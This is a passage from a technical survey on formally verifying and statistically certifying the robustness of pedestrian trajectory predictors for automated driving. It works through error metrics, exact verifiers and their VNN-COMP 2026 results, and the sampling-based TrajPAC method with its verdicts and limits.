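A prediction can miss a crossing and still meet even the smaller thresholds, because the ADE averages the error over the whole prediction. Suppose the predictor predicts that the woman will stand at the kerb for all 4.8 seconds, but she steps out after 1.2 seconds. She ends up 4.5 m into the road, but the ADE is 1.88 m, within the 2 m threshold. If she steps out after 2.4 seconds, she ends up 3 m into the road and the ADE is 0.88 m, within even the 1 m threshold. A threshold on the FDE would catch both cases.

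The direction of an error also matters, because an error of 1 m along the pavement may be harmless, while the same error across the kerb can change whether the car should brake. Schumann and colleagues list attacks that measure error along or across the direction of travel, or by how close the predicted path comes to the car's path. Zhang and colleagues note that direction-based measures would also fit their definitions. A threshold that depended on the pedestrian's distance from the car's path would be even more useful, but it would require a map and the car's plan.

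### The straight-line rule worked out by hand

The straight-line rule, which Schöller and colleagues call the constant velocity model, is simple enough to verify without software. In their test on ETH/UCY, its errors of 0.39 m ADE and 0.83 m FDE were lower than those of every neural network that predicted a single path. They were also lower than the rule's errors in the 2023 comparison by Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, perhaps partly because Schöller and colleagues included tracks with as few as two future positions. The rule remains a common baseline. In *TrajEvo* (2025), Zhao, Hua and colleagues started from it in an automated search for better rules, but noted that recent networks are more accurate on data like their training data.

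From the last recorded position p₀ and the one before it, p₋₁, the rule predicts (t + 1) · p₀ − t · p₋₁ for step t. Errors of e₀ and e₋₁ in these positions therefore move the prediction by (t + 1) · e₀ − t · e₋₁. Each error is at most r along each axis, and the worst case occurs when the two have opposite signs:

largest shift per axis at step t = (t + 1) · r + t · r = (2t + 1) · r

With r = 0.03 m, this is 0.09 m at step 1 and 0.75 m at step 12. When both axes have the worst errors, the distance is √2 times as large. The average of 2t + 1 over the 12 steps is 14, so the largest ADE between the original and the altered prediction is

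√2 · 14 · 0.03 m ≈ 0.59 m

This exceeds TrajPAC's threshold of 0.5 m, so the rule is not purely robust. The result is exact because the same pair of errors is the worst at every step. It also holds for every pedestrian because the shift doesn't depend on the track, whereas a guarantee for a neural network is usually local. The rule would pass with a radius of 2.5 cm or less.

Averaging the velocity over the last seven steps makes the rule much more stable. The intermediate positions cancel, which leaves (p₀ − p₋₇)/7 as the velocity. The largest shift per axis becomes (1 + 2t/7) · r, or 0.13 m at step 12, and the largest ADE shift falls to 0.12 m. For comparison, TrajPAC's best-of-20 upper bounds on one Zara1 track at the same radius were 0.35 m for MemoNet and 0.45 m for Trajectron++.

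The averaging that makes this rule stable also makes it less accurate when someone turns. Suppose the woman walks along the pavement at half a metre per step, turns at a right angle and keeps walking across the road. The table gives the results one step after the turn.

| | Velocity from the last step | Velocity averaged over seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ADE shift for r = 0.03 m | 0.59 m | 0.12 m |
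| Purely robust at s = 0.5 m | No | Yes |
| ADE with an exact track | 0 m | 3.94 m |
| Largest ADE with errors up to 0.03 m | 0.59 m | 4.06 m |
| Label-robust at s = 1 m | Yes | No |

Each rule is robust under one definition and not under the other. The averaging rule takes six steps, or 2.4 seconds, to bring its ADE below 1 m. By then the woman is 3 m into the road, and a car at 50 km/h has travelled 33 m. Neither rule can predict a turn before it begins. In the scene that Schöller and colleagues show, the worst prediction was for a pedestrian who made a sudden, sharp turn.

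Window choice also affects comparisons with vehicle predictors. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) includes three constant-velocity baselines with different windows to show that its model beats more than just the noisiest one.

Within an L2 ball of radius 0.1 m, the averaging rule's prediction can move by at most 0.32 m at step 12, against 1.77 m for the last-step rule. Comparison with the boxes of Bahari and colleagues requires the distance from the centre of the box to a corner, which is 0.45 m for the averaging rule and 2.50 m for the last-step rule. That distance averages 0.99 m for their smoothed EqMotion, more than twice the averaging rule's figure, even though the averaging rule takes 2.4 seconds to catch up with a turn.

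## Exact proofs and their computational limits

A deterministic verifier produces a non-probabilistic proof that covers every track in the permitted set. Nobody seems to have published such a proof for any of the five pedestrian predictors that recur in this literature, or for a predictor of vehicle paths. Zhang and colleagues used sampling in TrajPAC (2023) because the popular predictors are very large and give random outputs, which makes deterministic methods hard to apply. Verification tools have improved a great deal since then, and the predictors' size is now a smaller obstacle than their internal operations.

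### From a network to a list of cases

A neural network alternates linear steps, which multiply and add numbers, with simple nonlinear functions. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If each unit's input keeps the same sign across all permitted tracks, a ReLU network reduces to a linear function of the track, whose largest value is easy to find. The difficulty comes from *undecided* units, whose input is positive for some permitted tracks and negative for others.

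A simple example is the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is the error in one coordinate and lies between −0.03 and 0.03 m. Both units are undecided, since the input to each can be positive or negative. The simplest verifier bounds each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.03, so the verifier bounds the sum between 0 and 0.06. The true range is 0 to 0.03, because the two units are never positive together. Splitting on the sign of x recovers the true range, because f(x) equals x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x ≤ 0, and both cases range from 0 to 0.03.

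A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver treats such cases as logical conditions. The user supplies the network's equations, the permitted range and the opposite of the desired property, here f(x) > 0.03. For each ReLU, either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. The solver looks for an x that meets all of these conditions. Any such x is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

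*Mixed-integer programming* expresses the same choice with inequalities. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting the switch a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. An optimiser searches all tracks and all switch settings for the largest error.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang) calls a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds. It is *complete* if it also never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. SMT and mixed-integer programming are sound and, given enough time, complete. But m units with undecided signs can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of signs, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10¹⁵ for 50. At a thousand combinations per second, checking every combination for 50 units would take roughly 36,000 years.

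### Bounds that avoid most of the cases

*Bound propagation* passes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, computing an outer bound on every intermediate value. It is sound but incomplete, since a loose bound may fail to prove a property that holds. The interval version, which gave 0 to 0.06 above, is fast but ignores how values depend on one another. This loosens the bounds most when a predictor uses each predicted position to compute the next.

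Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the error of the straight-line rule. Written step by step, the rule computes each new position as twice the latest one minus the one before, so p₁ = 2p₀ − p₋₁, p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀, and so on. If both recorded positions may be wrong by 0.03 m along an axis, interval arithmetic bounds the error at 0.09 m at step 1, 0.21 m at step 2 and 0.51 m at step 3. At step 12 the bound is 1,420 m, while the true worst case is 0.75 m.

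*Linear bound propagation* keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so the dependence survives, and for the straight-line rule it gives exactly 0.75 m. For an undecided ReLU it uses two straight lines that enclose the bend:

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the tiny network, the upper lines for the two units are 0.5x + 0.015 and −0.5x + 0.015. They add up to 0.03, so linear bounds give the true maximum without splitting. For some functions, linear bounds can't do this. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 0.03) peaks at 0.015, but even the best choice of α gives an upper bound of 0.0225.

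*Branch-and-bound* closes such gaps. The verifier computes linear bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit and splits the problem in two, with the unit's input at least zero in one part and at most zero in the other. It bounds each part, drops the ones it can prove and splits the rest again. For g, a single split on the sign of x is enough, giving a maximum of 0 on the negative side and 0.015 on the positive side. One bound can settle a branch that contains millions of sign combinations, so the verifier may need to check only a tiny fraction of them.

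### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in the 2017 paper that introduced the SMT solver Reluplex. *BaB-prob* (2025) cites them for the claim that formal verification is NP-hard. The proof converts logic problems called 3-SAT into networks. In 3-SAT, each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the question is whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all the clauses. A ReLU network can take the variables as inputs and compute whether every clause holds, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

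This result describes the worst case as networks grow, and does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. A predictor with ten undecided units requires solving at most 1,024 linear problems, which a laptop can do. Even the puzzles themselves can often be solved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

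Difficulty also depends on how the developer writes the network. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units, which makes the proof harder. Training can produce networks with fewer undecided units, and some designs have a structure that allows fast special-purpose algorithms.

### What the tools can verify in 2026

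VNN-COMP is an annual contest that runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. A case consists of one network, one permitted input set and one property, and a tool solves it by proving or refuting the property. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94 per cent). It is a branch-and-bound tool that runs on a graphics processor. It tunes the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent and uses β to include the constraints from each split in the bounds.

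The table gives its results on six benchmarks. Where the limit varied or Ladner and colleagues give only a total, the time is an average per case.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision advice for aircraft, fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL: remaining life of an aircraft part, convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 62 of 62 |
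| Vision transformers with 2 or 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, convolutional | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Checking the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the properties.

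VGG-16 has 13 times as many parameters as MemoNet, the largest of the pedestrian predictors with a known size, so parameter count alone does not make a network impossible to verify. The tiny vision transformers were harder to verify than VGG-16. This comparison is not quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 cases change only a single pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes cases that simple linear bounds could already prove. Still, a transformer with 76,000 parameters can be harder to verify than a far larger convolutional network.

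A deterministic proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases but gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark would rarely expose false proofs, because its designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples.

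Rounding causes smaller disagreements. In a 50-case benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and the runner-up, Vibecheck, for 17 counterexamples, so at least one case was credited as both proved and disproved. The rules don't penalise a counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 0.0001. For a position in metres, that would be a tenth of a millimetre, which hardly matters when predicting where a pedestrian will walk.

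### The closest results to a pedestrian predictor

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network or a trajectory predictor. The most similar benchmark is Collins RUL, whose networks predict a component's remaining useful life from a window of sensor measurements over time. Seven tools solved all 62 of its cases. Its robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 inputs to change by 5 to 40 per cent. One pedestrian's track also has 16 coordinates, but TrajPAC's set has 80 with four neighbours.

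Results on driving networks are more limited. On the traffic sign benchmark, all 36 cases that α,β-CROWN solved were refutations, and no tool proved any network robust for any image. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu explain how the solver Marabou could check a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. For instance, it could prove that no small change to the input makes the network label a fast reaction as slow. They point out that such guarantees cover only small regions around individual inputs. To cover larger regions, they suggest grouping similar inputs with the same label and verifying a region around the centre of each group.

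In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the solver Marabou to check a network that parks a simulated car. The network reads signals from the vehicle and 61 laser distances from each of five successive frames. For three scenes close to other cars, Marabou checked whether the network could issue a dangerous command, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn, and found no such command. However, each check fixed the input to one recorded observation, so running the network would have given the same answer. To study noise, the researchers repeated each check 1,000 times with random disturbances, and in one test 11 per cent of the runs produced the dangerous command. They leave proofs over a range of inputs to future work.

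### Recurrent networks

Trajectron++ processes a track with a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at every time step and passes its internal state to the next. A verifier treats this as a deep network with one copy of the layer per step. With 128 units and 8 steps, 1,024 units could be undecided, and any looseness in an early bound carries into all the later ones.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, measured how much splitting can help. They raised the perturbation radius until plain linear bounds failed, then split a few influential units and tried again at that radius. Their data included pen strokes of handwritten digits, which are more like walking tracks than photographs are. For a network with 16 ReLU units, splitting made verification succeed for 20 of 50 samples when the strokes had 30 steps, but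 for only 5 when they had 45.

Lin and Hong also tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common recurrent design in which *gates* control what the network remembers. Each gate multiplies one changing quantity by another and uses smooth curves instead of ReLUs. For LSTMs with 32 units that read digit images in one step, plain bounds failed to verify 16 of 50 samples, and splitting verified 14 of those. With seven steps, plain bounds failed on all 50 and splitting verified 8. A recurrent pedestrian predictor may need 20 steps, 8 for the past and 12 for the future. Failure to verify a sample doesn't show that the network is fragile, because their method is incomplete and they limited the number of splits.

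### Attention and interactions between people

AgentFormer uses *attention*, which compares every element of the input with every other and gives each pair a score. The score multiplies two numbers that both depend on the track, and no straight line or plane follows a product closely. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound their product from above:

q · k ≤ q − k + 1 and q · k ≤ k − q + 1

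At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but both planes give 1. Splitting helps less here than for a ReLU, which becomes exact after one split. Halving both ranges reduces the gap at the centre to a quarter of its size, and further halving never removes it completely.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved on an older method that always used the same plane by letting an optimiser blend the two planes separately for each product. On sentiment classifiers with six layers, this increased the largest change they could prove harmless by up to 3.6 times. They perturbed a single word of each sentence, while the sets for pedestrians disturb every position in a track. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

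*Softmax* then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a predictor attends to two neighbours whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately must allow for a total anywhere between 0.24 and 1.76, although the total is always 1. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a fast way to compute the exact worst case of a softmax-weighted sum when only the range of each score is known. They also proved that any further improvement needs information about how the scores vary together. They tested the method on small image models.

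Attention requires more computation when a scene contains more people. In AgentFormer, five people with eight positions each give 40 elements, so every attention head in every layer computes 40² = 1,600 scores. The vision transformers in the competition divide an image into 4 or 16 patches, which gives at most 256 scores between patches.

Other ways of handling interactions make the predictor's output jump rather than change smoothly. If a predictor considers only neighbours within a certain distance, a 3 cm shift in position can add or remove a neighbour. A shift of that size can also change which stored tracks MemoNet retrieves. The verifier then has to check a separate case for every set of neighbours or stored tracks that could result.

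### Random samples and diffusion

If the developer fixes a predictor's random numbers in advance, each sampled path comes from an ordinary deterministic network and can be verified separately. A predictor that draws 20 paths then needs 20 proofs, and the guarantee covers only those random numbers.

Alternatively, the verifier can treat the random numbers as extra inputs with a limited range. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for networks that generate camera images of a vehicle from five inputs, the distance to the vehicle and four random numbers. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 cases. But numbers drawn from a normal distribution are unbounded, so any finite range leaves out some possible paths, and the guarantee is again only probabilistic.

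Diffusion models such as MID are even harder to verify because they run the same network many times. If every step loosened the bounds by 10 per cent, 100 steps would make them almost 14,000 times too wide. Splitting could tighten them, but every step adds more undecided units to split.

### Designing a predictor for verification

Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) still report that exact methods often require too much computation for practical use. This is a fair judgement of verifying a large predictor after training, but it applies less clearly to a predictor designed for verification.

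Small predictors can be accurate enough to be worth verifying. Snapshot has 140,000 parameters, which is within the range of the Collins RUL networks, and it predicts pedestrian movement in real traffic more accurately than the straight-line rule. A network of that size, built only from convolutions and ReLUs and with a fixed number of neighbours, should be a realistic target for today's tools, at least for small perturbation radii. Verifying Snapshot would also require a separate set of permitted map inputs.

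The property should be manageable too. Where the kerb is straight, "the final predicted position stays on the pavement" is a single linear inequality, which the tools handle directly. The average displacement error contains squares and square roots, so a developer could bound the coordinates separately or add the error calculation to the network as extra layers, as a power-grid benchmark in VNN-COMP does with its own nonlinear formulas.

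Tool support is less of an obstacle than it was. The software library behind α,β-CROWN accepts recurrent networks and transformers, though the competition didn't test how well it handles recurrent ones. New tools have also become easier to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 cases.

*Certified training* goes further and optimizes a network for tight bounds during training. Another VNN-COMP benchmark shows the drawback. Konstantin Kaulen used certified training to produce its image classifiers, which were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. ε is the largest permitted change to each pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

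| Classifier | ε | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for four times the radius reduced the standard network's clean accuracy by 26 percentage points. The wide network was slightly more accurate than the standard one at 2/255 but harder to verify. Classification accuracy can't be converted into metres of prediction error, so how much accuracy a pedestrian predictor would lose is unknown. Like the averaging rule, a network that gains from tight bounds may react slowly to turns, and a developer would have to test for this separately.

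An exact proof covers only one observed track and the perturbations allowed around it. With a limit of 100 seconds per case, a car would record 250 new positions of the same pedestrian before the verifier timed out on the first track. Developers could use such proofs to compare predictors before release, but not to check predictions while the car is driving.

A bound on the network's *Lipschitz constant* avoids this problem. The constant L is the most the output can change per unit change in the input, so an error of size R moves the prediction by at most L · R on any track. For the final position in the L2 norm, L is 17.7 for the straight-line rule and 3.2 for the version that averages over seven steps. Keeping the shift within 0.5 m for an L2 error of 0.1 m requires an L of at most 5.

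Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) compute upper bounds on L for recurrent networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. In a simulated system of liquid tanks, their bounds stayed reasonably tight as the sequences grew longer. They also found that errors in the network's initial state matter more than people often assume. This is relevant to pedestrian prediction because a recurrent predictor may restart whenever the tracker picks up a new person.

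*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the idea to image classifiers trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. The certifier computes the bounds once and then checks each output as the network produces it. Its developers also proved the certifier's code correct, including its handling of rounding errors. A pedestrian predictor would not need the check on each output, because the same margin L · R would apply to every prediction. However, L must cover the most sensitive of all possible tracks, so the margin may be far wider than necessary for a person walking steadily along the pavement.

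## Guarantees by sampling and a fitted linear model

Running a predictor is much easier than reasoning about its internal operations. A tester can alter a recorded track at random thousands of times, run the predictor on every version and note the largest error, but the worst permitted track may not be among those tested. In TrajPAC, Zhang and colleagues fit a simple function to the errors from such runs and calculate the function's maximum over the whole permitted set.

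### From random tracks to a verdict

TrajPAC analyses one recorded scene at a time:

1. Draw K altered versions of the scene. Every coordinate of the pedestrian's and the neighbours' tracks changes by an independent random amount, uniform between −r and r.
2. Run the predictor on each version and record its error D, the best-of-20 ADE. The reference path is the ground truth for label robustness and an original prediction for pure robustness.
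3. Fit an *affine* function to the errors, which is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate's change: β + α₁δ₁ + … + α_dδ_d. Choose the coefficients that make the largest misfit, λ, as small as possible.
4. Take the function's maximum over the permitted set and add λ.
5. Compare the result with the safety threshold s.

Step 3 is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly:

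minimise λ, subject to −λ ≤ β + α₁δ₁ + … + α_dδ_d − D ≤ λ for every sample

Step 4 needs no search, because an affine function over a box peaks at a corner. Each coordinate with a positive coefficient takes the value r and each one with a negative coefficient takes −r:

upper bound = β + r · (|α₁| + … + |α_d|) + λ

Suppose only two coordinates matter and the fitted function is 0.50 + 4δ₁ − 3δ₂, with λ = 0.12 m. For r = 0.03 m, the function's maximum is 0.50 + 0.03 × 7 = 0.71 m. Adding λ gives an upper bound of 0.83 m, so the answer for a 1 m threshold is YES. If the fit were poorer and λ were 0.35 m, the bound would be 1.06 m. TrajPAC would then search for a real counterexample among the samples and at the corner where the fitted function peaks. If the predictor's error exceeded 1 m at any of these points, the answer would be NO, and otherwise UNKNOWN.

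Li, Sun and colleagues developed this method for image classifiers in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) and called their tool DeepPAC. They chose affine functions because a neural network usually behaves almost linearly within a small region. Zhang and colleagues had to extend the method to predictors with random outputs.

The fitted function is useful because it extends the trend in the error to the corners of the box, which random samples rarely come near when the box has many dimensions. If the error rises equally with all 16 coordinates of a lone pedestrian's track, the largest increase among 4,300 random samples is typically about half the increase at the worst corner. With four neighbours and 17,000 samples, the fraction is about a quarter.

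### How many samples are enough

The margin λ covers the misfit at the sampled tracks, but the permitted set contains infinitely many others. *Scenario optimization* addresses the unsampled tracks. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced it in 2006 for designing control systems that must satisfy infinitely many constraints. An engineer solves the problem for a random sample of the constraints, and a theorem limits the share of the remaining ones that the solution can violate.

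The reason is that the solution of a linear program with v unknowns generally depends on at most v of its constraints, and removing any other constraint leaves it unchanged. If a new sample falls outside the fitted band, it would supply one of those v constraints if the program were solved again with that sample included. Each of the K + 1 samples is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that a new sample falls outside the band is at most v/(K + 1). For a lone pedestrian, the program has 18 unknowns (16 slopes, β and λ), so with 4,321 samples this probability is at most 0.4 per cent.

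That figure is an average over many possible batches, and a single batch may be unluckier. The theorem in TrajPAC therefore has two parameters. The error rate ε is the largest share of random cases that may fall outside the band, and the significance level η is the largest acceptable chance that the batch was too unrepresentative for this to hold. With T_p past positions and N neighbours, the required number of samples is

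K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T_p(N + 1) + 1)

With 8 past positions and TrajPAC's setting of 0.01 for both ε and η, the formula gives about 4,300 samples for a lone pedestrian, 17,100 with four neighbours and 36,300 with ten. These figures leave λ out of the count of unknowns; including it, as DeepPAC does, would add 200 samples to each. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so MemoNet, with 10.7 million parameters, requires no more samples than a tiny network would.

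Most of these samples are needed to fit the slopes. Without the slopes, a tester would need 459 samples, however many neighbours there are, to be 99 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of random cases have an error no larger than the largest one sampled, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

*Focused learning*, also from DeepPAC, reduces the number of slopes. A first batch of samples gives a rough fit. TrajPAC then selects the κ coordinates with the largest coefficients, freezes the other coefficients and fits only the selected ones again on a fresh batch of K₂ samples. The guarantee comes from the second batch alone, so a poor first fit can loosen the bound but can't invalidate it. The size of that batch limits κ:

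κ ≤ εK₂/2 − ln(1/η) − 1

For Trajectron++, MemoNet and AgentFormer, the second batch had 12,000 samples, enough for 54 coefficients. MID is very slow to run, so Zhang and colleagues used 3,000 samples, enough for nine coefficients.

Image classifiers need focused learning far more than pedestrian predictors do. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, Li and colleagues ran out of memory trying to solve a linear program with 7,065 unknowns and more than 630,000 constraints. A pedestrian with ten neighbours gives only 178 unknowns. TrajPAC used 42,000 samples for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, 30,000 of them in the first batch. A direct fit would have needed fewer than 42,000 for any scene with up to eleven neighbours. Focused learning does save runs for MID, whose two batches total 7,000 samples, because a direct fit would need about 7,500 with just one neighbour.

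### The verdicts on 15 tracks

Zhang and colleagues chose three tracks at random from each of the five ETH/UCY scenes and analysed them with r = 0.03 m and thresholds of 1 m (label) and 0.5 m (pure). The table shows the number of each verdict and each predictor's average best-of-20 ADE on the same tracks, unperturbed.

| Predictor | ADE, unaltered (m) | Label robustness: yes / unknown / no | Pure robustness: yes / unknown / no |
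|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 8 / 3 / 4 | 8 / 6 / 1 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 1 / 0 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 | 1 / 1 / 13 | 6 / 6 / 3 |
| MID | 0.30 | 5 / 2 / 8 | 13 / 1 / 1 |

Accuracy on unaltered tracks predicts these verdicts poorly. AgentFormer was about as accurate as MemoNet but received one YES for label robustness, while MemoNet received eleven. MID was the most accurate and received five. The verdicts also varied by scene. Nine of the twelve label verdicts were YES on the Hotel tracks, where errors were already small, compared with three of twelve in the crowded Univ scene.

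The sample of tracks is small, so MemoNet's 11 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 45 and 92 per cent. On three further tracks from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with a radius of 2 pixels and a threshold of 50, Trajectron++ received NO every time under both definitions, while MemoNet and MID received mixed verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues consider their bounds tight because they are close to the largest sampled error. For label robustness, the average gap was 0.20 m for MemoNet, 0.24 m for Trajectron++ and MID, and 0.38 m for AgentFormer. For pure robustness, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 m. A gap of 0.38 m is large relative to a threshold of 1 m and helps explain some of the UNKNOWN verdicts. A bound with a small gap may still be too low, because the largest sampled error can be well below the true worst case.

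The results at larger radii suggest that random outputs affect the verdicts as well. On the Zara1 track where MemoNet's label verdict went from YES to NO as the radius grew, the results for Trajectron++ hardly changed. At radii of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 m, its largest sampled error was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.91 m, and its bound rose only from 1.01 to 1.12 m, so its label verdict was UNKNOWN at all three radii. For pure robustness, the verdict for both predictors was YES at 0.03 and 0.05 m and UNKNOWN at 0.1 m, where the bounds were 0.57 m for Trajectron++ and 0.72 m for MemoNet.

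More than tripling the radius raised Trajectron++'s error by no more than 5 cm, so changes to the track probably don't cause most of it. A more likely cause is random sampling. Every run draws 20 new paths, and among tens of thousands of runs a few draws will be bad regardless of the track. One bad draw can make TrajPAC return NO even if the track hardly differs from the original. Repeating the analysis with r = 0 would show how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

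### Critical steps and critical paths

The fitted coefficients also indicate which parts of the input matter. Zhang and colleagues define a coordinate's sensitivity as the size of its coefficient divided by the size of the largest one. Positions with high sensitivity are *critical steps*, and tracks with high average sensitivity are *critical paths*. They found that recent positions and particular neighbours mattered, and that the pedestrian's own track was often the critical path.

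Someone who knows the critical steps can build an attack by changing only those positions. Another attack moves every coordinate to the corner where the fitted function is largest. It performed much like the gradient attack PGD. On average, its errors differed from PGD's by 0.06 m for Trajectron++ and 0.18 m for AgentFormer in the label tests, and by 0.03 m and 0.08 m in the pure tests.

For pure robustness, however, the slopes mean little. The distance from the original prediction is smallest near the unaltered track and grows whichever way a coordinate moves. For the straight-line rule, reversing all the errors leaves this distance unchanged. The best affine fit to such a symmetric function is flat, so any slope in the fit is due to chance in the sampling. A network that is nearly linear within the box has the same problem. The method's main advantage, its extension to the corners, then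 fails.

The Zara1 results fit this explanation. At r = 0.03 m, the corner attack on Trajectron++ moved the prediction by 0.18 m in the pure test, while the largest sampled movement was 0.37 m. In the label test, where an error can move the prediction towards the ground truth or away from it, the corner attack came proportionally closer to the sampled maximum, with 0.65 m against 0.86 m. Random draws probably account for part of both differences.

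### What one per cent leaves out

In 16 dimensions, a region that makes up less than 1 per cent of the permitted set can still span most of the range of every coordinate. One example is the region containing all tracks in which every coordinate lies in the top 74 per cent of its range. With r = 0.03 m, this means that no coordinate is more than 1.4 cm below its recorded value. The region includes the recorded track itself and makes up 0.74¹⁶ = 0.8 per cent of the permitted set, so with an error rate of 1 per cent, the predictor could fail on every track in it without contradicting the theorem.

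By the same arithmetic, tracks in which every coordinate is within 2.2 cm of the recorded value also fill only 0.8 per cent of the box. With four neighbours there are 80 coordinates, and tracks with every error below 2.8 cm fill less than 1 per cent. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its surface, so uniform sampling mostly tests tracks with at least one error near the limit.

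A real predictor is unlikely to fail throughout such a block and work everywhere around it, because a network's predictions usually change gradually when the input positions shift by a few centimetres. A developer can also check the prediction for the recorded track directly. But this reassurance depends on how networks usually behave, which is not an assumption of the theorem.

The straight-line rule, which narrowly fails pure robustness at r = 0.03 m, is a more realistic case. The inputs that break the 0.5 m threshold fill only about 0.2 per cent of the box, so the rule still meets a bare PAC guarantee with ε at 1 per cent. TrajPAC would almost certainly return NO, because 4,300 samples would include about seven or eight of the bad inputs. If the failure region were a hundred times smaller, the samples would usually include no bad inputs.

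For a predictor with random outputs, the guarantee allows failures in 1 per cent of cases, counted across both the random draws and the altered tracks. A predictor that returned 20 bad paths on one run in every 100, whatever the track, would satisfy it. At 2.5 predictions per second, that is a failure every 40 seconds. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the errors in these failures, which could be 1.1 m or 10 m.

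The significance level matters when someone runs many analyses. Zhang and colleagues ran 120 on ETH/UCY, counting both definitions. With η at 1 per cent, on average up to about one of those may have a true error rate above 1 per cent, and no one could tell which from the results.

Li and colleagues distinguish *PAC robustness*, in which at most a share ε of random inputs exceed the threshold, from *PAC-model robustness*, in which the whole fitted band must also stay below it. The second condition implies the first. In their smallest example, a network with two inputs, the score must stay below zero. The fit used 2,182 samples, and the top of the band reached −0.69, so the network met both conditions. Their plot marks inputs on the edge of the input box for which the network's true score lies outside the band.

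The additional condition makes a large difference in practice. Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, which tests PAC robustness without a fitted function, on 12 image classifiers, using an error rate of 1 per cent and 99.9 per cent confidence for both. PROVERO usually reported that a classifier tolerated changes of more than 100 out of 255 brightness levels, although PGD found misclassified images well within that limit. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the largest radius that a sound verifier could prove and the smallest at which PGD succeeded. A YES from TrajPAC is therefore better evidence than its formal wording suggests, at least for label robustness, where the slopes are informative.

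### Objections, and the check by attack

Bahari and colleagues object that TrajPAC's result depends on the distribution of the sampled noise, that the method often needs more than 30,000 samples, and that it gives no certain guarantee.

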